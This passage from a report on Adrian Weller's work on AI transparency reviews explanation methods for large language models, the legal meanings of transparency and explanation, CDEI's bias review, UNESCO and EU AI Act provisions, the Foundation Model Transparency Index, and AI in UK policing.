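Some obstacles to giving explanations to the people affected were technical. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow. When the insurer ran it anyway, it often picked the same few unusual drivers for everybody. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and three organisations warned that explanations could reveal private data or details of the model.

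Organisations also often didn't know what they wanted an explanation for. They tended to treat experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. Explanations often conflicted with that judgement, so some organisations had people check them before users saw them. I expect these checks to catch some nonsense, but an explanation that surprises an expert may be a faithful account of a bad model, as Weller illustrated with his beagle example.

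Most of the organisations that described their use of explanations were members of the Partnership on AI, which exists to promote good practice, so they may have been more interested in explanations than most. If so, the typical company probably gave even fewer explanations to the public. Bhatt and colleagues also didn't interview the people affected by decisions, so the study doesn't show what explanations those people would have wanted.

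Weller and colleagues also found that explanation methods can fail to show that a model is unfair, so regulators and auditors who do receive explanations can't rely on them alone.

### What has changed with large language models

Developers still seem to be the main audience. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who build systems in which several language models work together. Some thought it too early to offer users much transparency, but said that developers needed detailed logs to trace faults. Others wanted users to be told clearly what a system can't do. The catch-22 in the title is that transparency matters for long-term trust, but buyers first want proof that the system works. Since all 13 were developers at the same company, it isn't surprising that they stressed what developers need.

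It also remains hard to tell whether an explanation is any good. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) named this as one of their key challenges.

The methods have changed more. *Transparent AI* (2025) reports that two feature importance tools, SHAP (based on Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a simple formula around one case), are still widely used but often give unstable or inconsistent results for large language models. Scores for single words can also miss how phrases relate to each other. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives an example in which a model checks a claim about riots in "the most populous county in the USA" against evidence about Los Angeles County. The important link is between those two phrases, and separate scores for "USA" and "California" don't show it.

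Researchers have therefore moved towards explanations that language models write themselves, including chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its answer. These are much easier to read than a list of scores, but they may not be faithful. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it is unclear whether a model's answer follows from the reasoning it gives.

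One test of an explanation's faithfulness is to insert a word that changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. But Sun found that training a model to do better on one faithfulness test doesn't reliably improve its results on others. The tests seem to measure different things, so the problem Weller called open in 2019 remains unsolved.

Sun's thesis also includes a newer method called CLUE, which has little in common with the Cambridge method of the same name except that both explain uncertainty. When a language model checks a fact, the newer method gets it to explain its uncertainty in words by pointing to where the claim and the evidence agree or conflict. This suits text better than searching for small changes to an image or a table, as the Cambridge method does.

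Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model by its internal workings, is the current approach most similar to the 2018 lens. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes it as the dominant approach to understanding the most advanced language models. Researchers usually train a second network to imitate part of the model with only a few units active at a time, then label each unit from the texts that activate it. Because they add the labels after training, instead of starting with labels people had chosen as Adel and colleagues did, they can find properties that nobody thought to look for.

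However, the second network only approximates the model, so it lacks the guarantee that reversibility gave the lens. Ladner and Althoff found that small changes of wording can change which units are most active, and therefore the interpretation. This may be partly because the model itself reacts to the new wording. They also trained imitations that stay much closer to the original, but the approach can't yet check a whole large model at once.

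Users may find the evidence behind an AI's verdict more useful than a better explanation of the model. In a fact-checking study that Sun describes, people deciding whether to accept an AI's verdict generally considered the underlying evidence more reliable than the AI's explanation.

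## Advice to governments and work on standards

Companies seldom explain decisions to the people affected unless they have to. The law could require it, but lawmakers would first have to specify what they want, and lawyers and computer scientists use the key terms differently. In a short chapter, *How is ‘transparency’ understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*, Yeung and Weller (2018) tried to clarify these terms. This report counts the chapter as part of the project because it lists CFI among Weller's affiliations and its subject fits.

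### Explaining a decision and justifying it

According to Yeung and Weller, machine learning researchers increasingly use "transparency" to mean that someone can inspect a system's inner details, for example by reading all its code. "Interpretability" means that a person can understand why the system produced a particular output. Researchers also want to know where the data came from, who chose it and what they did to it before training.

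Lawyers start from the rule of law, which requires governments to publish their laws so that people can adjust their behaviour in advance. It also requires officials to have legal authority for what they do, which nobody can check without knowing their reasons. Lawyers therefore distinguish between giving information and explaining, a distinction Yeung and Weller take from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. "It is 4 pm" is information, while an explanation answers a "why" question. By that standard, a bank that published every weight in its network would have given information but not an explanation.

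Lawyers also distinguish an explanation from a justification. An organisation explains a decision by stating which factors it considered, how much each counted and how it combined them. To justify the decision, it must also show that it had the authority to decide, used no prohibited factors, followed any required procedure and reached a result within legal limits.

For the refused loan applicant described earlier, time at the current address made up 58% of the difference from a successful applicant. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't settle whether the bank may consider time at an address at all, which could disadvantage recent immigrants. A researcher might consider the job finished once the figure is right, but a lawyer would still have most of their questions to ask.

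Yeung and Weller also argue that people want to know why others treated them as they did, because only then can they judge whether the treatment was justified or at least excusable. This goes further than Weller's own paper, which mostly treats transparency as a means to ends such as safety. If people are owed reasons as moral agents, a lender must give reasons to the applicants it refuses, even if it has an excellent record. The two positions are compatible if good results are enough for a self-driving car but not for a system that judges people.

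Yeung and Weller offer little practical advice. They call for urgent work on what kind of transparency is appropriate, warn that transparency may reduce privacy, and promise a longer article. They also admit to "sweeping generalisations" about both professions, and they didn't survey either one.

### Weller's views on regulation

In the *Elson Ethics Lecture*, Weller (2018) said that whoever puts an AI system into use must be accountable for what it does. He called it dangerous to treat an algorithm as a person, because deployers could then blame the algorithm. He thought it could make sense to hold algorithms to a higher standard than people, since a program can repeat the same mistake millions of times. He also suggested that self-driving cars might have to store their last few seconds of data before a crash, like an aircraft's black box, so that an auditor could work out who was liable.

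He was more cautious about new laws. He opposed "reflex regulatory responses" and preferred a public body that would consider the issues over the long term, with a role for standards organisations too. He warned that compulsory disclosure can backfire, and mentioned MiFID II, a European law that makes certain financial market information public. He based the warning on the road network in which extra information slows every driver down, which is a reason to study the effects of such a law but doesn't show that MiFID II did any harm.

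### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The British government was already setting up a body of the kind Weller wanted, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). He joined its board for a two-year term from 26 November 2018, according to the UK government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*. The other ten members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the Bishop of Oxford. Weller's term must have been extended, because he was still a board member in March 2021, when *Review into Bias in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Macdonald, Ahamat and Weller, 2021) presented CDEI's largest piece of work on fairness.

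The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* states that CFI's research led the government to include AI governance in CDEI's remit. This is the university's account of its own influence, though it quotes a government official who says Stephen Cave "heavily shaped" CDEI's early programme. The account doesn't mention Weller.

CDEI's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. It came out a few months after a public row over the use of an algorithm in awarding exam results. CDEI found that it was difficult even to learn which algorithms British public bodies were using, and where. It recommended a mandatory duty of transparency for every public body that uses an algorithm with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. As a starting point,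 it proposed that each body publish:

- how the whole decision-making process works, and how the algorithm and any human overseers fit into it
- what type of model it is, what data it learned from, the known limits of that data, and what the body did to check for unfairness
- why the body designed the process this way, including its assessments of the effects on equality, privacy and human rights

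CDEI noted that people could arguably already request all of this under existing law, so it was asking for "more effective transparency" as much as for more transparency. It expected some exemptions, because publishing too much about a fraud detector would help fraudsters, and a supplier may own the details of its model. CDEI thought public bodies could usually deal with both problems by keeping the published description general. It accepted that national security might require keeping even the existence of a system secret.

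CDEI cited Weller's 2019 paper when it wrote that the term "transparency" is ambiguous and that transparency isn't always good in itself, which is direct evidence that his work influenced this text. It then warned that full publication could lead to gaming and discourage the development of new software, and that organisations could use selected facts to manipulate an audience. CDEI gave no source for these warnings, but they probably came from the same paper, which contains all of them. An appendix also lists a 2019 paper on reducing discrimination by Tameem Adel, Weller and others.

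Weller was on CDEI's board, so the citation is not quite outside recognition of his work. There is also no evidence that he was responsible for the recommendation. CDEI said the new duty should be based on the ideas of Onora O'Neill, who asks for information that people can find, understand, use and check, and the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who proposed seven questions to ask about any algorithm, such as whether something simpler would be just as good.

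Weller spoke for the board when the review came out on 27 November 2020. In CDEI's press release, he stressed "transparency and accountability" in decisions that significantly affect individuals. The same day, the *Daily Telegraph* published a comment piece in which he argued that humans can't escape accountability for decisions made by AI. In its preface to the review, the board similarly said that leaders remain accountable whether an algorithm or a team of people makes the decision, but this view is common enough that it could have come from any of the members.

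Under the proposed duty, public bodies would publish only general information about a system, so someone refused a benefit could read all of it and still not know why. CDEI said that public bodies should be able to explain how an algorithm reaches its conclusions, and it referred them to separate guidance on explaining individual decisions. But it didn't make such explanations part of the duty to publish.

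The tenure of the board's first members ended in 2021, and the board closed on 9 September 2023, according to CDEI's *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021).

### UNESCO and IEEE

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists Weller as a member of the expert group that drafted a recommendation on the ethics of AI for UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the group's 24 members wrote a first version online between March and May 2020. A consultation over the summer produced more than 50,000 comments, and the group revised its text by early September. The draft then passed to governments. About 300 participants, representing 102 member states as well as observers, worked on it in 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report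 of the Rapporteur* (2021). The member states adopted the Recommendation, which isn't legally binding, that November.

Parts of the Recommendation's final text are close to Weller's argument. It describes the aim of transparency as giving "appropriate information to the respective addressees", which is his point about audiences. It states that the right level of transparency depends on the context, because transparency may have to be balanced against privacy, safety and security. It also states that people should be able to get the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a member of staff who can correct the decision. Finally, it requires that a person or an existing legal entity can always be held responsible for an AI system, as Weller argued in his lecture.

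Elsewhere the text states that greater transparency contributes to more peaceful, just and democratic societies, and that one of its aims is to foster trust. Weller's paper gives reasons to doubt both claims. The drafting involved 24 members, thousands of comments and a hundred governments, so nobody could attribute a sentence to one member without records of the process. The idea of balancing transparency against privacy was also common by 2020.

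Even less information is available about his other committee posts. CFI's profile lists him as a member of a working group on explainable AI at IEEE, an international engineering association that writes technical standards, but doesn't name the standard or describe his role. The Royal Society's *Dr Adrian Weller* lists him as a member of a group on explainable AI at the society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from November 2019 to November 2024. These posts are evidence only that he took part.

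### What the law now requires

Britain has adopted part of CDEI's recommendation. CDEI helped the government pilot the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a standard form on which public bodies describe their algorithms. The first version came out in 2021, and in February 2024 the government announced that all its departments would have to use the form. The requirement was government policy, not law, and it did not oblige local councils or police forces to publish anything, although local government and policing were two of the four sectors CDEI had reviewed.

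The European Union went further with its AI Act of 2024. Yeung and Weller noted in 2018 that some people already had a legal right to an explanation of a fully automated decision, but that nobody was sure what the right covered. The AI Act is clearer. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, so this would cover the refused loan applicant, even if a loan officer made the final decision based on the score.

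Under the Act's original timetable, the rules for such systems start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like credit scoring. The proposal left largely unchanged the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot, which starts in August 2026. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data.

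### What AI companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy.

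The fall in the average overstates how much more secretive companies have become. Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024, every company in the index submitted a report on itself, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six of the 13 themselves. Still, some of the change is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

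Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than the others. This doesn't show that the code worked, because more open companies may have been more willing to sign. Five of the best-known developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one.

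Weller's argument implies that counting disclosures is only a first step. Regulators and researchers can use most of what the index covers, but a company could score 100 without explaining a decision to the person it affects.

### AI in policing and the courts

Weller now works on AI in law enforcement, where the person affected may go to prison. He is one of 14 people on the team of PROBabLE Futures, a project led by Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University. It runs from May 2024 to March 2028, according to Responsible AI UK's *PROBabLE Futures*, and is separate from the CFI project.

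The team studies systems whose outputs are only probable, such as facial recognition, especially when one system's output becomes another's input. Suppose the police use three tools in a row, each of which is right nine times in ten if its input is correct. All three will be right only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but a prosecutor who sees only the last result may think it is 90% reliable. An explanation of the last tool wouldn't reveal the problem, because that tool may have worked correctly on a false input.

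The project worked with the National Police Chiefs' Council to produce a checklist for responsible use of AI. The College of Policing has published the checklist, and it has gone to every UK police force. In June 2026 the team launched a public map of AI tools in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. The map lists 70 tools that are in use, on trial or in development. In 2020 CDEI found very few in operation in British policing, though it was counting more narrowly.

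The map gives the public some of the information that CDEI had asked public bodies to publish themselves. The accompanying report makes 26 recommendations to the Home Office, the Crown Prosecution Service and others. Responsible AI UK summarises the report's findings as "adoption is outpacing governance", with human oversight that too often exists in name only.
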